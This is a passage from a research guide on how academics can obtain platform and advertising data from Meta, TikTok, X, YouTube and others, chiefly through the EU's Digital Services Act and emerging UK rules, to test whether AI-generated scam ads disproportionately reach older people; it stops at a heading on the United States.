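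Researchers must send TikTok a copy of their work at least 30 days before publication, according to UCSB DREAM Lab's *The TikTok API*, a university guide to the tool. They must also refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything the API no longer returns. A study of scam videos would therefore lose its best examples as moderators removed them.

X sells access to anyone with a developer account. When NetLab UFRJ assessed it in 2025, $200 a month bought 15,000 posts and $5,000 a month bought a million. Users on the cheaper plan could search only the previous seven days. A team on that plan would have needed 13 months to collect 187,778 posts, the size of the Canadian election dataset, and by then most of the posts would have been too old to search. X introduced pay-per-use pricing in 2026, which NetLab thought might cost some users more.

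NetLab also applied for free access under the DSA, but X refused after about two months without giving a reason. NetLab found no field in X's API for AI-generated content. X's developer terms restrict sharing collected posts, so researchers have usually published only the posts' identification numbers, which other teams must pay to look up.

YouTube's ordinary API is free and covers all public videos, but strict quotas make large studies difficult. Its researcher programme offers academics at accredited universities a larger quota. *The Problem with TikTok's New Researcher API Is Not TikTok*, published in 2023 by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that researchers in the programme had to refresh their data regularly, could not share it and had to give YouTube an advance copy of their work. For each video, the API gives total views but no breakdown by viewer.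 Since October 2024 it has also shown whether the creator disclosed realistic altered or synthetic content.

### How much of a feed the tools return

Bekavac and Mayer tested whether the Meta and TikTok tools return the posts users see. They ran two sockpuppet accounts, each with the profile of an adult man in Switzerland. One browsed Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election. The other was the TikTok account already described, which browsed the For You feed around the 2025 German election. An AI model scored each post for political relevance, and the accounts liked the high-scoring posts. Software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser. Together the accounts collected more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours.

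Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer looked for the same posts in the research tools. This was simple for TikTok, because each video's web address contains a number that the API accepts. Meta's library gives posts new identification numbers, so they had to search for each account and then for each caption. They checked by hand 79 posts without captions and 35 whose captions were not unique.

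The platforms' research tools found about 75 percent of the TikTok posts and 50 percent of the Instagram posts. For those posts, they supplied 17 percent of the data fields that TikTok sends to a browser and 42 percent of those that Instagram sends.

These figures come from two accounts with partly political feeds, so they don't measure the coverage of either platform as a whole. The Instagram figure is also out of date. Meta once excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, and 49.35 percent of the posts came from such accounts, which closely matches the figure. Meta cut the threshold for viewing posts to 1,000 followers in November 2024, before the matching began, so the 50 percent is probably the share of posts that a researcher could have downloaded.

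In November 2025 Meta lowered the threshold again, to 100 followers. Bekavac and Mayer calculate that this rule would exclude only 2.47 percent of the same posts. The actual share may be lower, because Meta applies the threshold to personal Instagram accounts but not to business or creator accounts. Deleted posts would still be missing.

The 17 percent figure is older still. It comes from a comparison other researchers made in July 2023, when TikTok's API had 32 fields and its website had 186. TikTok has since added several fields to the API, including the AI tag. Counting fields is also a crude measure because, as Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge, not every field matters for research. A missing field showing whether Instagram restricted a post's sharing could matter more than fifty missing fields that control its layout.

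Neither Meta's nor TikTok's research tool includes live broadcasts or expired stories, although Meta has added stories that users pin to their profiles as "highlights". TikTok's tool also leaves out creators under 18. Posts from a new Facebook or Instagram account can take up to four days to appear in Meta's library, so a scam account that Meta closes within that time may never appear.

The request limits can be too low to follow even one user's feed for a week. Each sockpuppet saw 200 to 300 posts in about an hour of browsing a day, so a researcher who used one query per post would use up Meta's weekly allowance on three to five days of a single feed. Comments are harder to collect, because the ten most discussed posts in the collection each had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments, and the weekly cap is 500,000.

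Two other studies of TikTok's API found similar problems by different methods. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, used the API to look up videos from viewing records that TikTok users had donated. It returned nothing for one in eight of the videos, including some ads, for no apparent reason. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing Big Data Hindered by Bias*, compared the API with manual collection and found demographic biases and inconsistent metadata. In February 2026, TikTok extended the API to all public videos, including those it doesn't recommend in the For You feed. This may have closed some of the gaps, but TikTok's announcement isn't enough to tell whether it did.

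Both companies' terms restrict how researchers can check the official data. To do so, Bekavac and Mayer needed an independent copy of the feed and had to link it to that data, and the terms restrict both steps.

### Advertising archives

Tools for searching public posts are unsuitable for finding most scam ads, because an advertiser can pay to show an ad without publishing it as an ordinary post. Ads are listed in separate archives, which the DSA requires very large platforms to publish.

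Meta's Ad Library is the most useful tool for testing the scam claim. Anyone can search it online without applying for access. For ads shown in the EU and Britain, it covers current and past ads of every kind and gives the age and gender of the people each ad reached. The highest age band, 65 and over, matches the claim. NetLab UFRJ found that in Brazil researchers can extract data only on ads about politics and social issues. The United States has a similar gap, because Meta removes other ads from the library when they stop running.

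TikTok's archive covers ads shown in the EU and Britain and keeps them for a year after they were last shown. NetLab UFRJ found that it gives the ages, genders and interests the advertiser selected, but not the ages or genders of the people who saw the ad. It has no information on the use of AI, and its figures for how many people saw an ad are too coarse to be useful. It keeps an entry for many ads TikTok has removed, with the reason for removal, even when the video is gone. A researcher could count those entries to estimate how many ads TikTok removed as scams. Reading the archive with code requires approval, under developer terms that Sifaoui (2025) describes in *TikTok updates its Developer Terms to introduce Commercial Content Library access*.

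In the EU, Google's archive covers all ads from the past year, but its downloadable data omits the ads' content and the age of their audience. Users must search by advertiser rather than by keyword, which is a serious flaw for research on scams because a researcher who does not already know a scammer's name cannot find the ads. LinkedIn offers data on ads worldwide, but includes delivery dates and targeting only for ads shown in the EU. It returns a link instead of the ad itself.

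Other archives barely worked. The files NetLab downloaded from X's EU archive were empty, and Snapchat's archive returned errors or no results. Pinterest let visitors browse ads but not search them by keyword or download the data.

### Testing the scam claim with each tool

The table applies these tools to the claim that AI-generated scam ads disproportionately reach people over 65.

| Tool | Covers paid ads? | Exposure by age? | Marks AI content? | Strongest conclusion about scams |
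|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Content Library | No | No, total views only | No | These accounts posted scams, which had this many views |
| TikTok research API | Not reliably | No, total views only | Yes, with many gaps | This many scam videos had an AI tag |
| X's paid API | Not reliably | No, total views only | No | These accounts posted scams this often |
| YouTube API | No | No, total views only | Only if the creator disclosed it | These channels posted scams, which had this many views |
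| Meta Ad Library, EU and Britain | Yes | Yes, as people reached | Not reliably | These scam ads reached older people more than comparable ads did |
| TikTok ad archive, EU and Britain | Yes | No | No | These advertisers chose to target older people |
| Google ad archive, EU | Yes | No | No | This advertiser ran ads on these dates |

Only Meta's Ad Library lets researchers test the claim about exposure, and only in part. Suppose the imaginary platform from earlier published a similar archive and each person saw each ad once. A researcher who found and labelled every synthetic scam ad could divide the number of times each age group was shown these ads by the number of times it was shown any ad, or by its number of users if a survey supplied that figure. Either calculation would give the exposure ratio of 1 calculated earlier.

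An ad archive does not count the unpaid posts that people saw, so she could not discover that scams made up three times as large a share of everything on older people's screens. She could use it to disprove the claim that older people see these ads more often, but not the complaint that the platform fills their feeds with scams.

These calculations would be hard because nobody can label every scam ad in the library, so the researcher would have to work from samples. Comparing similar ads is more realistic. She could take synthetic scam ads shown in Germany in one month with the audience set to all adults, and compare them with ordinary ads that had the same settings in the same month. Suppose people over 65 made up 36 percent of those the scam ads reached and 18 percent of those the ordinary ads reached. Neither the advertisers' age settings nor Facebook's general popularity with older Germans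 could explain this difference.

She would then have evidence of a skew in delivery, but not of its cause. The library does not publish advertisers' bids or objectives, or Meta's predictions of who will click. If the scammers had asked for clicks and the ordinary advertisers for views, that might account for part of the gap. A third set of scam ads made without AI would show whether the skew was specific to synthetic ads.

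The library's reach figures also don't show how often each person saw an ad. If an ad reaches 1,000 older people and 1,000 younger people, but each older person sees it six times and each younger person twice, the two groups have equal reach even though older people received three times as many impressions. Adding up the reach of many ads counts the same person once for each ad they saw. If a hundred scam ads each reached 1,000 people, a researcher can't tell whether they reached 100,000 different people or the same 1,000 people each time.

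Her sample would also miss scam ads that avoid her search terms and any that Meta had deleted from the library, as it did when Japanese regulators were looking. If the missing ads were aimed at a different age group, the comparison would be wrong, and she couldn't detect the error from the library.

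## Apply for data under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to request the records that Meta's Ad Library leaves out. It also gives them the right to access public data and search advertising archives. These rights apply only to platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

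### Three routes

Article 40(12) of the DSA covers data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers apply directly to the company. They don't need a university post, so non-profit groups can qualify. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and need it to study a "systemic risk", the DSA's term for serious harm that a platform's design or use may cause in the EU. Meta and TikTok provide this access mainly through the Meta Content Library and TikTok's research API, which have the gaps already described.

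If a platform turns a researcher away, the researcher can complain to a national regulator or to the Commission. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the Commission gives no opinion on individual cases but uses complaints to look for systematic breaches. Peers writes that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a very large platform for breaking the Act.

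Article 39 requires very large platforms to publish an ad repository that anyone can search. For each ad, the repository must give the content, the advertiser, who paid, the dates, the main targeting settings and the total number of people reached. Each entry must stay up for a year after the ad last ran. The article doesn't clearly require a breakdown of viewers by age, which Meta publishes and TikTok does not.

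Article 39 also limits research on scams. When a platform removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the repository must replace the ad's content and the advertiser's name with the reason for removal. The repository still includes the ad's targeting settings and reach, but researchers can't look at the ad to judge whether it is AI-generated.

Amazon won a court order postponing its obligation to publish information about advertisers, but Peers records that the EU's Court of Justice overturned the order after the Commission appealed.

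Article 40(4) covers data that platforms do not publish. The researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. If the coordinator in the platform's home country accepts the application, it grants her vetted researcher status for that project and sends the platform a "reasoned request", a legal demand for the data. The European Commission's delegated act, in force since 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure. Researchers outside the EU can apply too, as the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin points out, but the risk they study must be in the EU.

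The table shows how much of the data listed earlier each route could supply.

| Record | Article 40(12), public data | Article 39, ad repositories | Article 40(4), non-public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions of the content, by group | Total views only | People reached, by age on Meta only | Yes |
| Total impressions and active users, by group | No | No | Yes |
| Labels for synthetic content | Labels that users can see | Not required | Results of the platform's own detection, if it keeps them |
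| Senders' audience settings | No | Main settings | Yes, in detail |
| Eligible audience | No | No | Yes, if the platform can reconstruct it |
| Ranking or auction scores | No | No | Possibly, but the platform may object that they are trade secrets |
| Removals and their timing | Only as posts that go missing | Reason for removal, without the ad's content | Archives of moderated content |
| The platform's own experiments | No | No | Yes |

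Researchers may ask for the data in the last column. Most of these entries match examples in the delegated act, which also lists advertising prices and data used to personalise recommendations. Whether a platform will supply this data is still untested.

### Preparing a request about scam ads

Suppose a researcher at a German university wants to test on Facebook the claim that AI-generated scam ads disproportionately reach people over 65. Meta has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will decide on the application. Its guide, *Article 40 DSA* (2025), lists seven conditions, which cover affiliation, independence, funding, security, necessity, purpose and publication. According to the guide, the official portal accepts only one platform at a time, so covering Instagram as well would take a second application.

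**Purpose.** The research must help to explain a systemic risk, and its findings should help to assess what the platform does about it. The DSA's list of risks includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, among them consumer protection and non-discrimination. Fraudulent ads are illegal, so illegal content is the easiest risk to argue, followed closely by harm to consumer protection. Discrimination is harder to argue because the study still has to find out whether the algorithm shows older people more scams. She could base the application on illegal content and consumer harm, and present unequal exposure by age as the research question. She can also cite the Commission's preliminary finding of December 2026 that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of scam ads.

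The most detailed public account of a refusal suggests that the purpose condition need not be the obstacle. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team cited a Commission investigation to show that the risk was systemic. The application failed five of the seven conditions, but purpose was not among them.

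**Affiliation.** Every applicant must prove a tie to a research organisation, for example with an employment contract. Civil society groups can count as research organisations if they do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. Coimisiún na Meán assesses only documents in English or Irish, so the German researcher should have her contract translated. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team, based at two Dutch universities, failed this condition because they sent documents in the wrong language.

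**Independence and funding.** Applicants must declare that they have no commercial interests relevant to the project, and disclosing an interest does not satisfy this requirement. If a colleague on the scam project also advised a bank on fraud, the team would have to consider leaving him out. The funding statement should name each funder and give the amount, nature and duration of its support, including grants still under review.

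Vetted researchers can't share the data with anyone not named in the application, and the regulator has no express procedure for adding people later, so the students who will label the ads have to be applicants from the start.

**Data.** Under the delegated act, applicants give the format and scope of the data and, where possible, the specific attributes. A draft for this invented project might read as follows.

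| Data requested | Specification | Why the study needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Totals | Daily impressions and active users on Facebook in Germany, split into ads and unpaid posts, by declared sex and age band (18–34, 35–49, 50–64, 65 and over) | To calculate rates per user and per impression |
| 2. Sample of ad impressions | 10,000 ad impressions drawn at random from each age band, with the ad's text, image or video and destination link, but no user's identity; to include ads that Meta later removed | To find scam ads, including those Meta missed |
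| 3. Advertisers' choices | For each ad in the sample: audience settings, whether the advertiser uploaded a list of people, objective, bid and budget | To identify sender targeting |
| 4. Delivery | For each ad in the sample: impressions and eligible users by day, sex and age band | To measure delivery skew |
| 5. Predictions | For each ad in the sample: average predicted response by age band | To test whether click prediction explains the skew |
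| 6. AI labels | For each ad in the sample: marks read at upload, detector scores and any label shown to users | To check the coders' judgments |
| 7. Repeated exposure | The number of users in each age band who saw none, one, two to five, or more than five of the ads that the team identifies as synthetic scams | To find a heavily exposed minority |
| 8. Documentation | A codebook, and a dated list of changes to ad delivery and scam enforcement | To avoid mistaking a change in the system for a change in exposure |

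The period would be 90 days, and the format would be plain data files. Item 7 depends on labels that the team will make only after seeing item 2, so the application must describe both stages. The rules have no express procedure for changing the regulator's request on the researcher's behalf after the regulator has sent it to Meta.

**Necessity.** The researcher has to show that she needs each item and that less would not do. The size of the sample is easy to defend with figures. Suppose, as on the imaginary platform, that ads make up 30 percent of what older users see and 10 percent of what younger users see, and that 1 percent of the ads in each group are synthetic scams. Item 1 gives the first two percentages exactly. The sample in item 2 would contain about 100 synthetic scams per group, which gives an estimate of the third. The exposure ratio is then:

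(0.30 × 0.01) ÷ (0.10 × 0.01) = 3

With 10,000 ad impressions per group, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2.3 to 4.0. With only 1,000, it would run from about 1.2 to 7.2, which is too wide to be useful. A sample of everything on people's screens, including unpaid posts, would need about 67,000 impressions per group to match the precision of 10,000 ad impressions. She can therefore tell the regulator that her design needs about a seventh as many records as that more obvious one.

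She must also explain why public sources aren't enough. Coimisiún na Meán expects applicants to consider public data first, but under the delegated act, poor quality or an unsuitable format can justify a request for non-public data. The Ad Library counts people instead of impressions, contains no bids or predictions, and omits the content of removed ads. Each gap helps justify a particular item in the table.

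**Security and data protection.** The request involves personal data even without account numbers, because ads show real people and some advertisers are individuals. The application must therefore state a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The delegated act points to a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest. The GDPR gives stricter protection to "special categories" of data, which include religion, ethnicity and political opinion but not age. A study of whether synthetic content reaches Muslims more than others would therefore need a further legal basis, such as the GDPR's provision for scientific research.

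She should also attach a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data. The GDPR requires one when the risk is high, and Coimisiún na Meán recommends one in cases of doubt. The security plan should name the risks and the measures against them, and a commitment letter from the university can support it. In the talk that Bruns summarised, Katrin Weller of GESIS said that applicants must also meet ISO 27001 and 27002, two international information security standards.

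She can propose how to receive the data, for instance as files or in a secure environment. The operator of a secure environment has to log researchers' access, so if Meta ran it, Meta would have a record of when the researchers worked and perhaps of what they did. That is a reason to propose an independent operator.

Goanta and Iamnitchi used the kind of data plans that had won them research grants, but the regulator found the plans insufficient. They describe the procedure as "an institutional application with a researcher's face" and advise applicants to involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A project across two universities may also need a contract that settles who is liable if data leaks.

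**Publication.** Applicants must promise to publish their results free of charge, and to explain how they will do so without exposing personal data. They can't show the data to peer reviewers. Another team that wants to check the findings must apply separately, so applicants should publish their code and the exact wording of their request.

### From submission to access

The researcher can apply directly to Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, or through Germany's coordinator, which would forward the application with a non-binding initial assessment. Coimisiún na Meán encourages EU researchers to apply through their home coordinator because it expects many applications. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the decision, but found that it fell entirely under Irish law. Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* also lets the regulator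 demand more information from an applicant and set a deadline for it.

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Within 80 working days of submission, Coimisiún na Meán either sends Meta a reasoned request or tells the researcher why it can't. It may take longer if it gives reasons and a new date.
2. Meta has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can argue only that it doesn't have access to the data, or that giving access would seriously endanger its service's security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
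3. Coimisiún na Meán has 15 days to decide on the amendment.
4. If Meta disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline. The two sides have 20 working days to agree on a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. Meta pays for it. If it fails, the regulator's decision stands.

These limits add up to about eight months, even if the regulator needs no extra time. Meta can also go to court at any point.

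Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are not an automatic ground for refusal, although they can justify stricter conditions of access. Item 5, Meta's predictions, is most likely to prompt a trade-secret claim. Because it is listed separately, the regulator could move it into a secure environment, or drop it, without affecting the rest. Without the predictions, the researcher could still measure the skew, but she couldn't say how much of it came from click prediction.

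The act does not explicitly require platforms to preserve data while an application or dispute is under way. If Meta deleted its impression records after 30 days, like the hypothetical company in Motyl and colleagues' example, a request for records of last summer's ads would come too late. The researcher could instead request data for the 90 days starting when the regulator sends its request to Meta, and ask the regulator to require Meta to keep those records.

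Once access begins, Meta must supply the documentation needed to understand the data. It can't limit the use of standard analytical tools or impose its own rules on storage, refreshing and deletion unless the regulator's request includes those restrictions. This is a considerable improvement on TikTok's research API, whose users must delete whatever the platform has taken down. Researchers would still face continuing monitoring and could lose access at any time, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide to the procedure by the law firm Matheson.

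### The dispute over what counts as "data"

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examines ten submissions that companies made while the Commission was drafting the delegated act, covering 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta said that platforms should not have to create new data, for example by building new logging systems. If regulators accepted all of these arguments, researchers would get no raw records, no documents, and no tables that the platform had not already made.

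Meta's argument bears on the scam request. Meta presumably has every fact needed for items 1 and 7, but may have no table that arranges them by age band and number of exposures. If calculating that table counts as creating data, Meta could answer that the data doesn't exist, which the delegated act recognises as a possible ground for amendment. The counter-argument is that querying existing records creates nothing new. Meta's objection is stronger against a request that it start recording something, such as how long each person looked at an ad.

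The researcher could avoid the dispute by asking to run the calculation herself on individual records in a secure environment, but that would expose far more personal data to her team than a finished table would. A narrow definition of "data" can therefore reduce privacy. She could make this point to the regulator by proposing access to the individual records as a fallback.

The definition matters even more for research that relies on documents. Goanta and Iamnitchi asked for TikTok's internal guidelines on enforcing its rules, which are not a quantitative dataset. For the scam claim, the equivalent would be the instructions that tell Meta's reviewers when to remove an ad. Annabell found that platforms' data catalogues mostly focus on quantitative data, though Zalando, an online fashion shop, lists its experiments and moderation documents.

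Companies and researchers also disagree about which data is public, according to Weller. For example, a post in a large Facebook group that anyone can join may or may not count as public. If it does, a researcher can apply to Meta under Article 40(12), but otherwise she has to apply to the regulator under Article 40(4).

### Results so far

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported, citing a Commission official, that no researcher had yet obtained access.

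Weller said in mid-September that regulators had not approved any Article 40(4) request. By then the 80 working days had run out for all 49 applications, so each applicant should have had a refusal or a notice of delay. She said that coordinators review applications closely and may ask several rounds of questions before they consider approval. When a coordinator approves a request, it must publish an overview on the portal, so researchers will be able to confirm the first approval easily, and later applicants will be able to copy the overview's wording.

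It is unclear whether applicants or regulators are responsible for the lack of approvals. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of their refusal. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, before the regulators had published most of their guidance, and were refused on 19 February 2026. But two members of their team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure run with the European Research Council, and they had written about Article 40. Since they still failed five conditions, a typical social scientist would probably struggle too. The Irish regulator's workload is another likely cause, because most very large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

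For the scam study, it makes sense to apply early but plan for the possibility that the Article 40(4) data may arrive a year later or never. The researcher can start with Meta's Ad Library, which needs no approval, and leave the requested data for a second stage.

### Enforcement against X

The Commission has done more to enforce the rules on public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: a misleading blue checkmark for paying users, an unreliable ad repository, and obstacles to researchers. The third, which breached Article 40(12), accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*.

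X's terms had barred researchers from scraping, which means collecting public pages automatically, and its application procedure also hindered them. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* adds that X applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews and set tight quotas. The Commission also concluded that platforms can't use prices to restrict research. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) recounts that this reasoning is public because Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026, calling it proof of censorship.

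In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop prohibiting them from scraping. It must also improve its ad repository's search and let researchers query the repository with code. X has six months to make the changes, and an external audit will follow. The board of national coordinators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak audit measures, and the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

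If X carries out the plan, a researcher could collect posts about a suspected scam without paying the fees that NetLab UFRJ encountered.

The plan may also not last, because X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the Commission held liable, asked the EU's General Court in February 2026 to annul the decision. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that the agreement on the plan doesn't halt the appeal. In *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), the company argues that Article 40(12) doesn't contain the duties about the scope and manner of access that the Commission read into it. It makes the same argument about Article 39 and ad repositories.

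The text partly supports this argument, since Article 40(12) requires platforms to give access "without undue delay" but doesn't mention fees, quotas or scraping. The Commission argues that a right to data means little if a platform can price researchers out or block them from collecting it. A win for X on this point could allow every very large platform to set stricter terms. X.AI Holdings could also win on its first three arguments, which concern whether the Commission could hold it liable for X at all. A ruling on those alone would leave the meaning of Article 40(12) open. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has asked to intervene in the case, according to Tech Policy Press' *X's Data Access Remedies*.

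### The findings against Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). It said their application procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A preliminary finding carries no penalty, and the company can contest it or offer binding commitments, as the shopping site AliExpress did in June 2025.

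Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its data access tools to meet the DSA's requirements. TikTok said loosening its safeguards would bring the DSA into conflict with the GDPR, and asked regulators to explain how to comply with both. Both companies have since widened what their tools cover. Meta settled other DSA charges with the Commission on 30 November 2026, but the case on researchers' access remained unresolved.

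## Find a route in the United Kingdom, the United States and elsewhere

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers risks in the EU, so it is of little use to someone studying which Americans or Indians see synthetic content. That researcher needs a national law, a lawsuit or inquiry that happens to uncover the right records, or a company willing to help. In *Data Access for Research*, McNally (2025) calls Article 40 of the DSA the first global mandate for research access to platform data. Most other countries have only bills or legal powers they have not used.

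### The United Kingdom

The British government can create a system of researcher access but has not yet done so. Section 125 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 20 August 2025, amends the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main law on harmful online content. The responsible minister may now make regulations that require platforms to supply information for independent research into "online safety matters", but has no duty to do so.

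The Act leaves most of the details to those regulations, including who may apply, on what grounds, for what fee and with what right of appeal. They could create "researcher access notices" (formal demands to a platform), enforced through inspections, fines and criminal offences. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could run the system, or the minister could set up a new body.

The Act defines independent research as any research not done on a platform's behalf, so a charity, a journalist or a bank could qualify unless the regulations exclude them. The regulations can't require a platform to break data protection law. But anyone deciding whether a disclosure would break that law has to take the new legal duty into account, which would make it harder for a platform to refuse on privacy grounds alone.

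Scam ads would probably count as an online safety matter, because the Online Safety Act already requires the largest services to tackle fraudulent advertising. The minister could still limit the regulations to other subjects, such as harm to children. Before making any regulations, the minister must consult Ofcom, the data protection regulator, platforms and researchers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set.

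Parliament had also told Ofcom to study the problem. Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025) sets out three options, some of which would be much more useful than others for testing the scam claim.

The UK government could clarify what the law already allows, such as scraping for research and data donation, in which users give researchers a copy of their own data. Ofcom thought this was unlikely to open up much non-public data. Alternatively, the government could require platforms to accredit researchers and supply data, with a regulator to enforce the duty. Researchers would have no say in which data they got, so they might receive something like the Meta Content Library, which shows total views but not viewers' ages.

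The third option is an independent intermediary between researchers and platforms. In one version, a researcher would ask the intermediary for a specific dataset, which could include private data, and the intermediary would work out the terms with the platform. This is close to the EU's Article 40(4) and could give researchers data on impressions by age band. In another version, the intermediary would hold the data or run a portal to it. This would suit requests for figures many researchers want every month, but not unusual requests, such as average predicted clicks for particular scam ads. Ofcom warned that intermediaries would be costly and complex, and doubted whether any existing body had the skills. It recommended combining several models.

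### The taskforce's report

Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, set up the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce in 2025 to press for better access. Its interim report, *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026), gives three examples of research limited by a lack of platform data. Born in Bradford, a large health study, can ask children how long they spend online, but the answers don't show what they see there. Psychologist Amy Orben blames the lack of evidence on social media and mental health mainly on companies that don't share data. Political scientist Katharine Dommett writes that researchers can't find out who is active in election campaigns or whether campaign material is a deepfake.

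Orben and Dommett co-chair the taskforce, so two of its three examples come from its own leaders. The examples show which questions researchers can't answer, but not how much harm has gone undetected as a result. Ofcom, which also heard from platforms, came to a similar view of the barriers.

The taskforce published its final report on 9 September 2026. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) lists the report's three main proposals: clearer legal guidance on scraping in the public interest, a standard process for data donation, and a statutory intermediary. According to Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, guidance on scraping could come soon, with legal protection for researchers later. Data donation could develop from one-off downloads into a continuous feed of a volunteer's data. The intermediary would take longest, because its governance,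 funding and technical design still have to be settled. Of the three, only the intermediary could supply a platform's complete figures on who saw which ads.

The government has been slow to act. On 30 March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords that the government had not published a consultation on the regulations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). She said officials were working with Ofcom, researchers and companies on a design. In June the taskforce complained that there was still no implementation plan. The government does not appear to have formally answered the final report, and the taskforce cannot compel it to.

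Industry lobbyists have reservations about the power itself. Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, published on a technology trade association's blog, objects that "online safety matters" could cover a very broad range of data, and describes the EU's experience as fraught. The EU's slow start supports the second point and is a reason to give a British scheme enough staff and clear rules, but it is a weak argument for having no scheme.

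For now, Meta's Ad Library is the best British source on the scam claim. Meta could stop publishing the British figures without breaching the DSA, which does not apply in Britain.

### What Ofcom can demand for itself

Ofcom already has strong powers to obtain platform data for its own work. In February 2026 it sent Meta, TikTok and X information notices, which are legal demands for answers. Ofcom requested six kinds of information, including user numbers, how many posts the companies had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports that the most serious breaches of the Online Safety Act can lead to fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

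Meta, TikTok and X all went to court. X called Ofcom's notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said that complying would cost millions of pounds. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, Meta objected that Ofcom wanted detailed information about seven of its services without a clearly defined purpose. Ofcom replied that it needed the figures to judge whether the new law was working, and that it had already narrowed its request.

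The companies also argued that Ofcom was evading the limits of a separate part of the Act, which makes platforms publish transparency reports and requires less information. The High Court rejected the whole challenge on 30 October 2026. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the judges saw the two systems as serving different purposes. Transparency reports inform the public, while the notices collect information for Ofcom's own use, and "it may well be that it could not lawfully be published".

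TikTok had argued that Ofcom decided as early as 2024 to build an in-house database and looked for a legal justification afterwards. The court accepted that Ofcom may have wanted the data for some time, but found that it had consulted the companies and kept an open mind. TikTok said it was considering the judgment, and Meta said it was disappointed.

The ruling therefore strengthens the regulator but gives researchers no access to data. Ofcom chooses the questions, and can ask only for what it needs to do its job. University researchers can't read the answers, check the calculations or add questions. Published accounts of the notices mention the number of users who saw harmful content but no breakdown by age, so that number would not be enough to calculate an exposure ratio even if Ofcom released it.

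A researcher may still be able to influence what Ofcom studies. The full version of Ofcom's 2025 report, *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services*, mentions a published research agenda, occasional secondments for academics, and letters of support for grant applications. A secondment might put her close to the data, but she would be working for Ofcom and would probably need its permission to publish.

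In November 2026 the chair of a House of Lords committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after new child safety duties began. Former minister Jeremy Wright replied that the law might not be failing, because harms could be multiplying while platforms kept pace (Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026)). Independent researchers could test his explanation with records of how much harmful content users posted, how much the platforms stopped and how much children saw, but none of them has these records.

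Even a regulator with legal powers can receive wrong answers. On 9 November 2026 Ofcom found that Meta had given inaccurate information in reply to five questions across two notices (*Investigation into Meta's compliance with statutory requests for information*, 2026). The fine was £450,000, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom had issued the notices under an older law, the Communications Act 2003. A researcher who received a finished table from Meta would have much less chance of spotting an error, so she should ask for overlapping figures, such as daily totals from two different systems, and check that they agree.

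### The United States

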